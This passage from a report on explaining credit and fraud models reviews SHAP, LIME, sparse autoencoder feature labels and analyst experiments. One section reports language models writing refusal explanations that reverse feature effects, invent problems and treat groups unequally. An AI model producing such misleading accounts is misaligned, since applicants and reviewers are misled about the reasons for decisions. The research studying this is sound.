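More recent work suggests that the methods agree better on which features matter than on their order. In the credit model with 17 features, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their overall top ten features but ordered those eight quite differently. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.43, so they agreed on the order of 20 of the 28 possible pairs, and with so few features even that much agreement could be chance. LIME's most important feature, whether the applicant owned a home, was only eleventh under SHAP. A reviewer who sees just the top three or four features would therefore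 often get a different list from each method, even if the longer lists look alike.

Shanklin and colleagues note a more worrying consequence of such ambiguity, which is that companies can select explanations that are hard to contest.

### Explaining 3,000 refused credit applications

In the FinRegLab and Stanford study, Blattner and colleagues tested commercial tools and open-source versions of SHAP and LIME on real US credit records. Each tool had to identify the four features most responsible for refusing each of 3,000 applicants. Five technology companies took part in this task. Because nobody knew the correct reasons, the researchers devised two indirect tests.

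In the first test, the researchers looked for another applicant with nearly the same values on the four named features. If those features explain the refusal, the model should refuse that applicant too. In the second, they improved the original applicant's values on the four features and checked whether the model would approve the application. For comparison, they ran both tests on four features chosen at random.

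| | Complex models: look-alikes approved | Complex models: refusals reversed | Logistic regression: look-alikes approved | Logistic regression: refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, highest positive values | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| Random features | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

A good tool produces few approved look-alikes and many reversed refusals. On complex models, SHAP did far better than random features, while LIME did only slightly better. On the logistic regression, LIME did better than SHAP in the second test, perhaps because LIME fits a simple sum and a logistic regression is close to a simple sum.

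How a tool ranked the features also made a large difference. The SHAP tools in the table chose the features that most raised the applicant's predicted risk. Two other SHAP tools ranked features by the size of their effect, ignoring whether they raised or lowered the risk, and the complex models approved as many as 24% of their look-alikes. A tool that ignores direction can list a feature that counted in the applicant's favour as a reason for refusing her. Two of the three LIME tools had the same flaw, which may explain part of LIME's poor result. But even LIME's best figure was 20%, far worse than the 6% of the worst SHAP tool that took direction into account.

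Most of the refused applicants were still refused after the researchers improved all four features. The tools may have chosen the right features anyway, because many applicants were far from approval and each feature may have only a small effect in a model with hundreds of them.

The tools often disagreed about individual features. On average, two SHAP tools shared 2.4 of their four features when explaining the logistic regression but only 1.3 for the complex models. Much of the disagreement came from near-identical features, such as 30-day and 60-day mortgage arrears. When the researchers sorted the features into 14 categories, agreement on the logistic regression rose to 2.8 out of four. It reached 3.3 with only four categories of loan product, but categories that broad make agreement easy, and a reason like "something about your credit cards" would be nearly useless.

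These results support using SHAP over LIME for complex credit models, and ranking by positive values. They are less informative about fraud queues because the study excluded fraud reviews and its tools identified features without turning them into reason codes. The researchers could not have fully tested that step, because the credit bureau that supplied the data had hidden some feature descriptions from the companies.

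### Does the same case get the same reasons twice?

Newer tests have concentrated on stability. Standard LIME and KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works with any model, rely on random samples. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) points out that rerunning either method on an unchanged case changes the attributions. Its main experiment replaced exact numbers with ranges, as a lender might do by recording an account as "under 30 days old". This hardly changed the order of the features, and rerunning LIME on the same data changed it more than the ranges did.

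A lender should therefore run its method several times on the same case before it interprets small differences. Fixing the random numbers makes a result repeatable but hides the uncertainty, which more samples or an exact method would reduce.

Researchers often measure stability with Kendall's W, which *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) applies to a model of credit card default:

$$W=\frac{12\,S}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

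Here *m* is the number of rankings, *n* is the number of features, and *S* is the sum of the squared differences between each feature's rank total and the average total. Suppose three runs rank the invented features A-B-C, A-B-C and B-A-C. The rank totals are 4, 5 and 9, with an average of 6, so *S* is 4 + 1 + 9 = 14 and *W* is 168/216, or 0.78. Identical rankings would give a *W* of 1.

Uddin and Aziz (2026), in *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection*, used this measure on 590,540 online transactions to compare SHAP rankings across 30 resampled sets. It was 0.99 for a model made of decision trees but only 0.50 for an LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences. Keeping only the five features that SHAP ranked highest for the LSTM, or removing them, gave results close to those for random features.

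The researchers used a different version of SHAP for each model, so the instability may come from the version as much as from the model. When they explained the LSTM with KernelSHAP instead, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.49. A bank that changes its fraud model, or just its SHAP software, should therefore repeat its tests.

Stability is also easy to achieve without accuracy. A method that always listed the phone number first would score a perfect 1. In the same study, a model that links transactions sharing a card or merchant scored 1.00 for stability, but its explanations were less faithful than the decision trees' explanations. W here compares rankings across whole sets of transactions, so a high value does not guarantee stable reasons for any one customer.

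Uddin and Aziz also tried using agreement between explanations to improve fraud detection. They combined the decision trees and the LSTM, and adjusted the weight of each for every transaction according to how well their SHAP rankings agreed. This ranked transactions slightly better overall than fixed weights did, but did slightly worse on a measure that balances missed frauds against false alarms. They blamed the LSTM's unreliable explanations.

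None of these tests protects against deliberate manipulation, since someone who controls the model or the explanation method can make the attributions look innocent.

Most of the tests also omit the last step, turning a feature into a phrase. A vendor can check part of that step automatically by comparing each phrase with the customer's record before displaying it. If the reason is declined PINs, for example, the record should contain at least one. This check would have caught the error in FICO's example, but not the rule about illnesses shorter than 50 years, which was true but uninformative to the expert.

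## Reasons built from model-internal features or written by language models

A lender can compare a reason with the customer's record only if the fact in question appears there. Declined PINs do. A number from the middle of a neural network does not, and neither an underwriter nor an applicant could tell whether it was right. Features fall into four kinds, listed here from the closest to a record to the furthest from one:

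| Kind of feature | Example | Could an underwriter check it? | Could an applicant dispute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded field | Stated income | Yes, against a payslip | Yes |
| Calculated aggregate | Applications from one phone number in 30 days | Yes, if she can open the applications behind the count | Partly, because he cannot see other people's applications |
| Compressed or anonymised component | One number that blends account age, deposits and other fields | Only if the lender can trace it back to the fields | Only after the lender has named the fields |
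| Model-internal feature | The strength of "feature 2,114" in a neural network | She can check only the records that activate it | He can dispute those records but not the feature |

A, B and C in the invented application all come from simple calculations on records that the reviewer can open.

### Components that blend several fields

Analysts often compress overlapping fields into fewer numbers. In principal component analysis, each new number is a weighted sum of the original fields. Suppose component 3 is 0.8 times account age plus 0.6 times monthly deposits, both measured in standard deviations from the average. An applicant with a very new account (−2) and slightly low deposits (−0.5) gets −1.9. Another with a fairly new account (−0.5) and almost no deposits (−2.5) also gets −1.9. Both would get the reason "Component 3 was low", although they would need to dispute different facts.

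A lender that controls the compression can attribute a fraud score to the original fields by treating the compression and the fraud model as one calculation. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (Samuelson, 2026) proposes withholding those fields from an outside vendor to protect privacy. The data owner's software compresses each record into a short list of numbers and sends only those numbers to the vendor's model. Samuelson argues that nobody could reconstruct the record from them. The vendor therefore cannot name the field that raised a score, so the lender has to work out the reasons itself.

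### How a sparse autoencoder finds a feature

Some newer financial models calculate their own features from raw transactions. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes one that predicts loan defaults at the digital bank Nubank, which deployed it to all its customers in one market. The model improved a standard measure of ranking accuracy by 1.25%. *TREASURE* (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model of payment sequences at Visa improved the detection of abnormal behaviour by 111% over production systems.

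For each case, a layer inside such a network produces a list of numbers called activations. A single number in the list often reacts to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the list as a sum of features, only a few of which are active in any one case. In the notation of Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, it encodes the activations *h* and then reconstructs them:

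$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The *W*s and *b*s are learned weights. The function σ removes negative values, and in some versions everything except the largest values, which leaves *z*, the strength of each feature. Each column of *W*<sub>dec</sub> is the direction that belongs to one feature. The reconstruction adds up these directions in proportion to their strengths. Training minimises

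$$\mathcal L=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{reg}}(z)$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a penalty that keeps most features at zero.

For example, suppose a layer produces just two numbers for an applicant, (9, 4). An autoencoder could express this as 6 units of a feature with direction (1, 0) plus 5 units of another with direction (0.6, 0.8), since 6 + 3 = 9 and 0 + 4 = 4.

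Real feature sets are much larger. *From Packets to Patterns* (2026), a study of people's behaviour as seen in encrypted internet traffic, turned lists of 64 numbers into 512 possible features, with at most 16 active at a time. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) extracted up to 34 million features from Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, with fewer than 300 active on average for each word or word fragment. Reconstructions from these features captured at least 65% of the variation in the layer's activations, so up to 35% of that variation may not belong to any feature.

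### From examples to a label, and from a feature to points

The autoencoder numbers its features but doesn't name them. To name a feature, researchers collect the inputs that activate it most strongly, often the top 20, and look for what they have in common. When there are millions of features, a language model usually does this. Another model then tests the label by using it to predict which other inputs activate the feature. In a fraud model, the inputs would be account histories, and an analyst would read the 20 that activate the feature most strongly.

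How much the feature matters to a score is a separate question. The most direct test is ablation, in which software switches the feature off and runs the rest of the network again:

$$\Delta_i=s(h)-s(h-z_i d_i)$$

Here *s* is the score that the later layers produce and *d*<sub>*i*</sub> is the feature's direction. If ablating a feature lowers the score from 720 to 610, the feature contributed 110 points in that case. As with removing A or B, the effects of several features may not add up to the total. Ablation requires a separate run for each feature, so researchers often start with a faster approximation based on the slope of the output.

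How strongly a feature activates is a poor guide to how much it affects a model's output. In one example, Templeton and colleagues had Claude name the capital of the state where the basketball player Kobe Bryant had played. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose removal changed the answer most. The fast approximation of each feature's effect found eight of those ten. An analyst who listed the most active features beside a fraud score would therefore probably include many that hardly affected it.

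### The feature labelled "money mule pattern"

A money mule is someone who lets criminals move money through her account. Suppose an analyst studies one feature of an invented fraud model, finds that all of its top 20 cases show money arriving and leaving within hours, and labels it "money mule pattern". The feature is active in 1,000 cases. When colleagues later read all of them, only 400 fit the label:

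| Cases, by strength of activation | Number | Fit the label | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 100 | 95 | 95% |
| All others | 900 | 305 | 34% |
| Total | 1,000 | 400 | 40% |

The other 600 include students who collect rent from their flatmates and pass it on to the landlord. The analyst never saw them, because labelling starts with the strongest examples. An underwriter who reads "money mule pattern" beside a file is probably looking at a case the label doesn't describe.

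The feature can have a real effect on the score in all 1,000 cases. If switching it off lowers a student's score by 110 points, the feature raised her score by that much, whatever its label. The 400 cases that fit the label also need care, because the label means only that money came and went quickly, and some of those people will have honest explanations.

The feature can also fail to activate when the pattern is present. If the lender's files contain 800 cases with this pattern, the feature missed half of them, and a reviewer who treats an inactive feature as reassurance will clear people she should have checked.

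So the label is a hypothesis about what activates the feature. Testing it means reading cases at every activation strength, including cases where the feature doesn't activate, which is much more work than reading the 20 strongest.

### How accurate the labels are

No published study appears to have applied a sparse autoencoder to a fraud, payment or credit-scoring model. The nearest work is the study of internet traffic, some research on finance-related features in general language models, and *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mambas Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (2026), which uses market data. Research on the internals of tabular models is very new in general. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) describes itself as the first study to use interventions to test what different internal parts of a general-purpose tabular model do.

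The evidence on labels comes from language models, where anyone can read the examples. Account histories are harder to read, so labels for them could well be worse. But a lender can check the labels against confirmed frauds, and most text has nothing equivalent to check against.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), features were active 85% of the time when their labels implied they would be. But the labels identified only 64% of the examples in which the features were active, because the labels described the strongest examples and missed weaker ones. The 64% is the closest real counterpart to the invented 40%.

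*Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) points out that labels also tend to be too broad. They can also be wrong. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examined cases in which a model's description of a feature differed from the existing label. Poor labels caused 43.5% of the apparent errors, and the model caused only 27%.

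Features failing to activate when they should is a smaller problem, at least among well-behaved features. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new texts resembling each feature's strongest examples. Of 1,347 features with very good label scores, 82 (about 6%) responded to half of the new texts or fewer. However, the researchers had first excluded most of their 10,000 sampled features, many because they were too rarely active or failed to respond even to shortened versions of their own examples.

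Good labels can still fail to distinguish one feature from another. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 features that experts had labelled by hand and found only 235 different labels. The label "plural nouns" was shared by 101 features. If five features of a fraud model were all labelled "money mule pattern", a reviewer would not know that they were different features, perhaps with different errors.

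A vendor that reports high scores on the standard label metrics has shown that its labels predict some activations, but not that the features matter to the fraud score. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), cited by both McCann and Gerasimov et al., found that features from networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, can score about as well as features from trained networks.

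### How stable the features are

Retraining an autoencoder from a different random starting point can produce different features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that only 30% of 131,000 features were shared between runs on a layer of the language model Llama 3 8B.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, changing only the starting point. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run contained a feature with a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. With more training, this unstable group levelled off at around 8%.

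In the miniature example, a second run could express (9, 4) as 10 units of (0.6, 0.8) plus 5 units of (0.6, −0.8). The total is the same, but the feature with direction (1, 0) is gone, and its cosine similarity with each of the new features is only 0.6. If an analyst had labelled it "money mule pattern", the label would have no matching feature in the new run.

The stable features accounted for most of the reconstruction of the activations, while the unstable ones mostly responded to superficial patterns such as word fragments. An older type of autoencoder had almost no unstable features, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately. Measuring stability also identified the untrained networks that label scores had missed. A lender that wanted to use internal features could train several autoencoders and keep only the features that recur. This would make the features more reliable,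 but it wouldn't improve the accuracy of their labels.

### What goes wrong when a label becomes a reason

"Phone number used on four other applications" describes records, while "money mule pattern" names a crime and seems to describe a person. A reviewer who copies the second label into her notes turns an analyst's guess about a neural network into an allegation. Templeton and colleagues give a similar warning about features related to deception in Claude, since a model can represent lying without lying. In a refusal letter, the label might also misdescribe the factor that the lender scored.

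A feature's label can also hide the fact that the feature stands in for a protected trait. Postcodes and shopping habits can stand in for ethnicity or national origin in any model, but a reviewer can at least see the word "postcode" in a reason. A neural network can combine dozens of weak clues, such as transfer times, currencies and shop types, into a feature that tracks a group more closely than any single field does. Suppose a feature labelled "irregular transfers abroad" is active for 20% of applicants born abroad and 2% of everyone else. If a tenth of 10,000 applicants were born abroad, the feature is active for 200 of them and 180 others, so people born abroad make up over half of those it counts against.

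The analyst can look for this by comparing how often the feature is active in each group, then switching it off to see how much the gap in scores narrows. Both tests need data about the groups, which many lenders don't hold. A lender that has seen the results and keeps the feature anyway will find it harder to argue that the criterion is neutral.

The third danger is that a feature's label may be plausible but wrong. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* tested features that seemed to detect reasoning and found that they can instead respond to simple cues that often accompany it. In a fraud model, the "money mule" feature might respond to new accounts, since mules often use them. The 110 points would then be due mostly to account age, which the reviewer could have checked in seconds, but the label would lead her to look for accomplices.

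### The case for using internal features anyway

These objections all concern the label on the reviewer's screen, but the model analyst can put the feature to better use. The 600 cases that didn't fit show that the model penalises students for sharing rent, which the lender can correct with better training data. *Position* (2025), a position paper, argues in its subtitle for using sparse autoencoders this way, to discover unknowns.

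An older experiment, reported in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021), supports the idea. People examined a network whose final decision used only a few internal features, and they could identify the pattern behind a feature in 20% more cases than with an ordinary network. The features could also be traced to specific words that anyone could check. When the researchers used the features to choose single words to replace in a text, the replacements reversed the model's sentiment prediction 73% of the time.

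A lender can do the same with transactions. Instead of "money mule pattern", the screen could show "eleven incoming transfers this month, nine forwarded within a day", with links to the transfers. The reviewer can check that statement, the applicant can explain the transfers, and the statement stays true even if the label is wrong. The analyst should first confirm that removing those transfers lowers the score. If it doesn't, the statement describes the account but doesn't explain the score. If this is too much work, the lender can calculate attributions for the transactions directly and ignore the internal features.

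### Turning attributions into prose

Language models can also enter the process at the other end, after someone has calculated the attributions. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, describe the usual procedure. Software gives the language model a prompt containing:

- the background of the dataset and an explanation of SHAP values
- the applicant's details, with averages for accepted applicants
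- the predicted risk and the threshold for refusal
- the three features with the largest SHAP values
- instructions on content and style.

Reasons written by a language model read better than a table, and earlier studies found that lay readers prefer them. But the model can add claims that its inputs don't support. Given A, B and C, it might write that the applicant "opened a new account shortly before applying, which suggests an attempt to avoid scrutiny". The account is nine days old, but nothing in the inputs supports the claim about motive.

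Van den Bulck and colleagues tested how often such texts depart from the attributions, and whether the texts are worse for some groups. They trained random forests on four public datasets, covering German loan applicants from the 1970s, Saudi employees, Portuguese school students and American law students. From each dataset they took 100 people with an unfavourable prediction. Five language models explained each case under three conditions: the prompt included the person's protected traits, such as sex, age or race, left them out, or gave a false value for one of them. The random forests never used these traits.

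A sixth model extracted the claims from each text so that the researchers could compare them with the prompt. For the loan applicants, when the prompt included the true traits, the texts were correct this often:

| Language model | Feature's value | Direction of its effect | Order of importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 92.7% | 93.0% |
| Mistral Large | 90.0% | 81.0% | 72.3% |
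| Ministral 14B | 91.7% | 67.8% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 96.1% | 60.5% | 74.0% |

The small models were weakest on direction. Across all datasets, 86% of direction errors presented something that had helped the applicant as a reason for refusing her. In the German data, for example, having no checking account counted in an applicant's favour, as did a credit history recorded as "critical". GPT-4o mini never described such features correctly. Van den Bulck and colleagues call these errors "plausible falsehoods", and a reviewer would struggle to spot them because they agree with common sense.

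Some texts also contained false claims. For a third of the students, all three listed features pointed towards passing, so none explained the prediction that they would fail. Both Mistral models then made up problems, writing that students who had never failed a class had "faced challenges in the past". GPT-4o mini wrote that employees with outside job offers had received few.

The prompt caused part of the problem. It listed the three largest SHAP values whether they raised or lowered the score, a practice that also hurt some tools in Blattner and colleagues' test on credit refusals. Software could separate the features that raised the score from those that lowered it before passing them to the language model, which would make the error much less likely.

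### Who gets the worse explanation

The errors affected women more than men. One to five years of work experience counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases. That much experience was more common among women (53%) than men (26%), so the text gave the right direction for the most important feature to only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. In the matching comparison by age, changing the stated age made almost no difference. The cause was therefore the work history itself, and leaving sex or age out of the prompt would not fix the errors.

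Other differences did come from the trait. Claude Sonnet 4.6 told 38% of non-white law school applicants that race or gender had played no part, compared with 12% of white applicants. When the prompt described the non-white applicants as white, the figure fell to 10%. The texts were limited to 250 words, and those containing this reassurance mentioned less than half as many of the applicant's other features. GPT-4.1 used less positive language about boys than about girls, and relabelling girls as boys reduced the positive language to the level used for boys.

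Only the two most expensive models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, showed no significant differences between groups once the prompt left out the protected traits. With 100 people per dataset, smaller differences could have gone unnoticed. The researchers used one prompt and did not ask applicants or staff to read the texts. All five models are now well behind the best available, so a lender using a current one should expect fewer errors. The results for small models still matter because a bank may run one on its own computers to avoid sending customers' files to an outside company.

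Requiring a language model to tie each sentence to a number only partly works. *SCAFDS* (Uddin, 2026) describes a system that drafts suspicious activity reports and restricts the language model to findings above a set threshold. In tests that relied partly on synthetic data, only 60% of the statements in its reports could be traced to such a finding. The remaining 40% is far too much unsupported content for a report of a suspected crime.

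A lender could use the researchers' extraction step to check every claim in a text against the record and the attributions before anyone reads it. In a manual check of 100 texts, the extraction was fully correct for 94. That is accurate enough to catch many false reasons in texts meant for reviewers, but fixed phrases that a person has approved are still safer for refusal letters.

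## Experiments with fraud analysts

A reason can be true, readable and faithful to the model and still not help a reviewer decide. Researchers have run very few experiments in which fraud staff judge cases with and without explanations, and the two most informative used the same three analysts.

### Students checking a model's alerts

*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) examines whether SHAP helps experts tell correct alerts from false ones. However, its 159 participants were mostly students, and the alerts concerned incomes and school grades.

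In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates judged ten people whom a model had predicted to earn more than $50,000 a year. For each person, they saw the model's confidence and five facts about the person, and said whether the prediction was right. They then saw the SHAP values and could change their answer. Accuracy was 59% without SHAP and 61% with it.

Because a non-significant difference doesn't by itself rule out a useful benefit, Weerts and colleagues ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data exclude any difference big enough to matter. They set that limit at 5 percentage points, and the data excluded a difference that large. Mental effort, which they measured on other cases, was also nearly the same, at 4.7 on a nine-point scale without SHAP and 4.8 with it.

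This is good evidence that SHAP did not help with this task. But people who have already answered may stick to their answer, and an underwriter's file is much longer than five facts, which anyone can read without help.

In the second experiment, 57 people, mostly graduate students, saw each 13-fact case only once, either with or without SHAP. SHAP again brought no significant benefit, but the estimate was so imprecise that SHAP could have halved the odds of a correct answer or more than doubled them. The researchers could not draw a conclusion about speed because the timings did not suit their statistical test.

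SHAP did change what participants thought about. For one school student, 11 of the 29 people who saw SHAP values mentioned the number of absences, compared with 2 of the 20 who saw none. Even a tiny attribution could draw attention to a fact. In the first experiment, participants often took a plausible explanation as evidence that the prediction was correct. That inference is sensible only if correct predictions come with plausible explanations more often than wrong ones do.

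### Similar past cases

The same researchers then tried giving analysts the outcomes of similar cases, which the file does not contain. The display in *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (2019) is a scatter plot of past cases around the new one. Closer points are more similar, and the colour shows whether a case turned out to be fraud.

"Similar" can mean having similar facts or similar SHAP values. Suppose the model treats payments above $10,000 quite differently from smaller ones. The facts of a $9,900 payment and a $10,100 payment may look almost identical, but the model scored them for different reasons. Comparing their SHAP values shows this difference.

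The researchers tested the display on simulated users, who estimated the chance that an alert was correct by counting nearby frauds and giving closer cases more weight:

$$c=\frac{\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{frauds}}1/d_j}{\sum_{j}1/d_j}$$

Here *d*<sub>*j*</sub> is the distance to past case *j*. If the invented application has a genuine neighbour at distance 1 and fraudulent ones at distances 2 and 4, the weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The estimate is 0.75/1.75, or 43%. A user who ignored distance would estimate 67%, because two of the three neighbours are fraudulent.

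These estimates mostly ranked alerts better than the model's confidence did on three of four datasets, including real fraud data from a Dutch bank. On the fourth, an income dataset, they did worse on average. Similarity in SHAP values worked best on three of the four datasets. On the fraud data, the estimates needed about 20 neighbours to beat the model's confidence, so showing an analyst only the most similar case would probably not be enough.

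Because a simulated user does the arithmetic perfectly and never gets tired, the test shows that the display contains useful information, but not that an analyst would extract it. Four fraud analysts at Rabobank tried the display and rated its usefulness at 5.6 out of 7, but nobody measured their decisions. The method also depends on knowing how past cases ended, and banks often don't know this in money-laundering work.

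### Three analysts and 1,300 payments

Jesus and colleagues, most of whom worked for the fraud-detection company Feedzai, asked three professional analysts who already used the online retailer's review system to judge 1,300 real payments from November 2019, all from the review band. The researchers picked the payments so that half were fraudulent.

The analysts first worked with the payment details alone, then with the fraud score added, and finally with the score and an explanation. The explanation came from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter. TreeInterpreter follows a case through the model's decision trees, much as the feature dashboard at Achmea did.

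| What the analysts saw | Payments | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Genuine payments declined | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

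With the score, the analysts were right about half the time, as they would have been by guessing. The drop from 62% was significant only at the lenient 10% level that the researchers used (p = 0.08). Explanations seemed to recover much of the loss, but none of those gains was statistically significant. The researchers had planned the explanation stage to detect differences of 15 points, so it could easily have missed a real gain of 9.

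Analysts worked faster with explanations than with the data alone. The speedup came from the score, since they were about as fast when they had the score without an explanation.

The analysts had about an eighth of the payments in common. Any two of them agreed on 77% of these with data only, 63% with the score, 64% with SHAP and 85% with LIME. Agreement may have been highest with LIME because its lists varied little, with one feature appearing in 90% of them. Agreement for that reason would count little in LIME's favour, and the analysts rated LIME the least helpful for deciding quickly.

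### The same analysts with realistic cases

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, brought the three analysts back. The retailer and the fraud model were the same, but each analyst saw only payments that were new to her. The researchers changed several things to bring the task closer to the analysts' real work:

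- Only 15% of the payments were fraudulent, the actual rate in the review band.
- Analysts could escalate a payment to a senior colleague as well as approve or decline it. The researchers assumed that the colleague would always be right and would take ten minutes.
- The main measure of a good decision was the money the retailer lost through mistakes, which the researchers called percent dollar regret.
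- Two placebo conditions showed explanations that contained randomly chosen features or irrelevant ones, such as whether the amount contained a 4.

The earlier study already compared the score alone with the score plus an explanation, which isolates the effect of the explanation. Adding placebos made it possible to check whether any effect came from the explanation's content or merely from having one on the screen.

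Each condition had 500 payments. The last column below subtracts ten minutes for each escalation from the average times, which seem to include that penalty.

| What the analysts saw | Dollar regret | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Genuine payments declined | Escalated | Seconds per payment | Seconds without escalation penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% | 79.2 | 44 |
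| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% | 51.3 | 38 |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% | 67.3 | 48 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% | 65.6 | 49 |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 57.7 | 42 |
| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% | 56.3 | 49 |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% | 62.2 | 53 |

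This time the score helped analysts, who became significantly more accurate and faster and escalated less than half as often. Adding an explanation to the score did not significantly change regret, accuracy or escalations, but SHAP slowed the analysts by 16 seconds per payment and TreeInterpreter by 14. The placebo explanations did about as well as the real ones.

The last column shows that most of the 28 seconds the score saved came from fewer escalations. The reviews themselves were only about 6 seconds shorter. SHAP added 16 seconds, 6 of which came from five more escalations among the 500 payments.

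Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that analysts were faster with random features than with SHAP because they saw the random features near the end of the experiment, when they had learned to ignore explanations. But without the time penalty for escalations, the two times are almost equal, so a drop in escalations explains the difference better.

The analysts said they were sure of their decision more often when they had explanations, in 27% of cases with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME, compared with 24% with the score alone. A retailer that chose a method by asking its analysts might well have picked LIME, which had the highest regret of all seven conditions. The analysts rated the placebos lower, but their results hardly changed.

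### Why the conclusions changed

The two studies agree on the central question, since neither found a significant difference in accuracy between the score alone and the score with an explanation. Amarasinghe and colleagues nevertheless describe their conclusions as drastically different from those of the first study. In the version published in 2024, they write that the first study attributed a statistically significant gain in accuracy to explanations, but Jesus and colleagues reported in that study that the improvement over the score alone was not significant.

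The score lowered accuracy by 11 points in the first study and raised it by 6 in the second. The share of frauds in each study explains some of this difference. If 15% of the payments in the first study had been fraudulent and the analysts' error rates had stayed the same, accuracy would have been about 77% with data only, 72% with the score and 78 to 80% with explanations. The first study's finding that analysts did best with data only therefore depends on its artificial mix of cases.

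The score still comes last after this adjustment, so the mix cannot explain the whole reversal. Error rates may also depend on what analysts expect. Analysts used to finding fraud in one case out of seven will probably approve too many payments when half are fraudulent. The reversal could also be due to chance, since the first study had only 200 payments with the score alone.

### Faster, more accurate or more profitable

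Dollar regret is the revenue lost through mistakes as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned:

$$\text{regret}=\frac{(\beta+\delta\lambda)\,V_{\text{declined}}+a\,V_{\text{missed}}}{(1+\lambda)\,V_{\text{genuine}}}$$

*V*<sub>declined</sub> is the dollar value of genuine payments that the analysts declined, *V*<sub>missed</sub> the value of frauds they approved, and *V*<sub>genuine</sub> the value of all genuine payments. The researchers assumed that a genuine customer later brings in λ = 3 times the value of the current sale. If an analyst declines her payment, the retailer loses the sale with probability β = 0.5 and her future business with probability δ = 0.1. A missed fraud costs *a* = 3 times its value. (The formula printed in the paper has the wrong sign for this cost, which would make missed frauds reduce regret.)

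With these numbers, a declined genuine payment costs 0.8 times its value. Missing a fraud of the same size is therefore almost four times as bad, but accuracy counts the two mistakes equally.

Approving every payment without looking can be more accurate but less profitable than reviewing them. Suppose 15 out of 100 payments of $100 each are fraudulent. An analyst who approves them all is 85% accurate, better than in any of the seven conditions, but her regret is 4,500/34,000, or 13.2%, which is worse than in any of them. If she instead catches five of the frauds but wrongly declines ten genuine payments, her accuracy falls to 80% and her regret improves to 11.2%.

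The same thing happened on a smaller scale when the analysts received the score. Nearly all the gain in accuracy came from declining fewer genuine payments, which is the cheaper mistake, while the share of frauds they caught barely changed. Regret therefore fell by only 0.6 points, which was not significant.

Regret also depends on the size of the payments. With LIME, analysts caught the same share of frauds as with random features and declined fewer genuine payments, but regret was higher (11.6% versus 9.0%), probably because the frauds they missed were larger. One missed fraud of $1,000 costs as much as wrongly declining 37 or 38 genuine payments of $100, so a few expensive cases can determine which method looks best.

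Regret leaves out the cost of the analysts' time. Amarasinghe and colleagues conclude that explanations made the outcome worse by slowing analysts without improving their decisions. But if an analyst's time costs $36 an hour, or one cent per second, the 16 extra seconds per review with SHAP cost 16 cents, while a missed $100 fraud costs $300 by the study's calculation. SHAP would cover its cost if it prevented one such miss in every 1,875 reviews, a benefit far too small for an experiment of this size to detect. When there is a backlog, however, the cost is higher than the analyst's wages because the extra time also delays other cases.

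### How much three analysts can show

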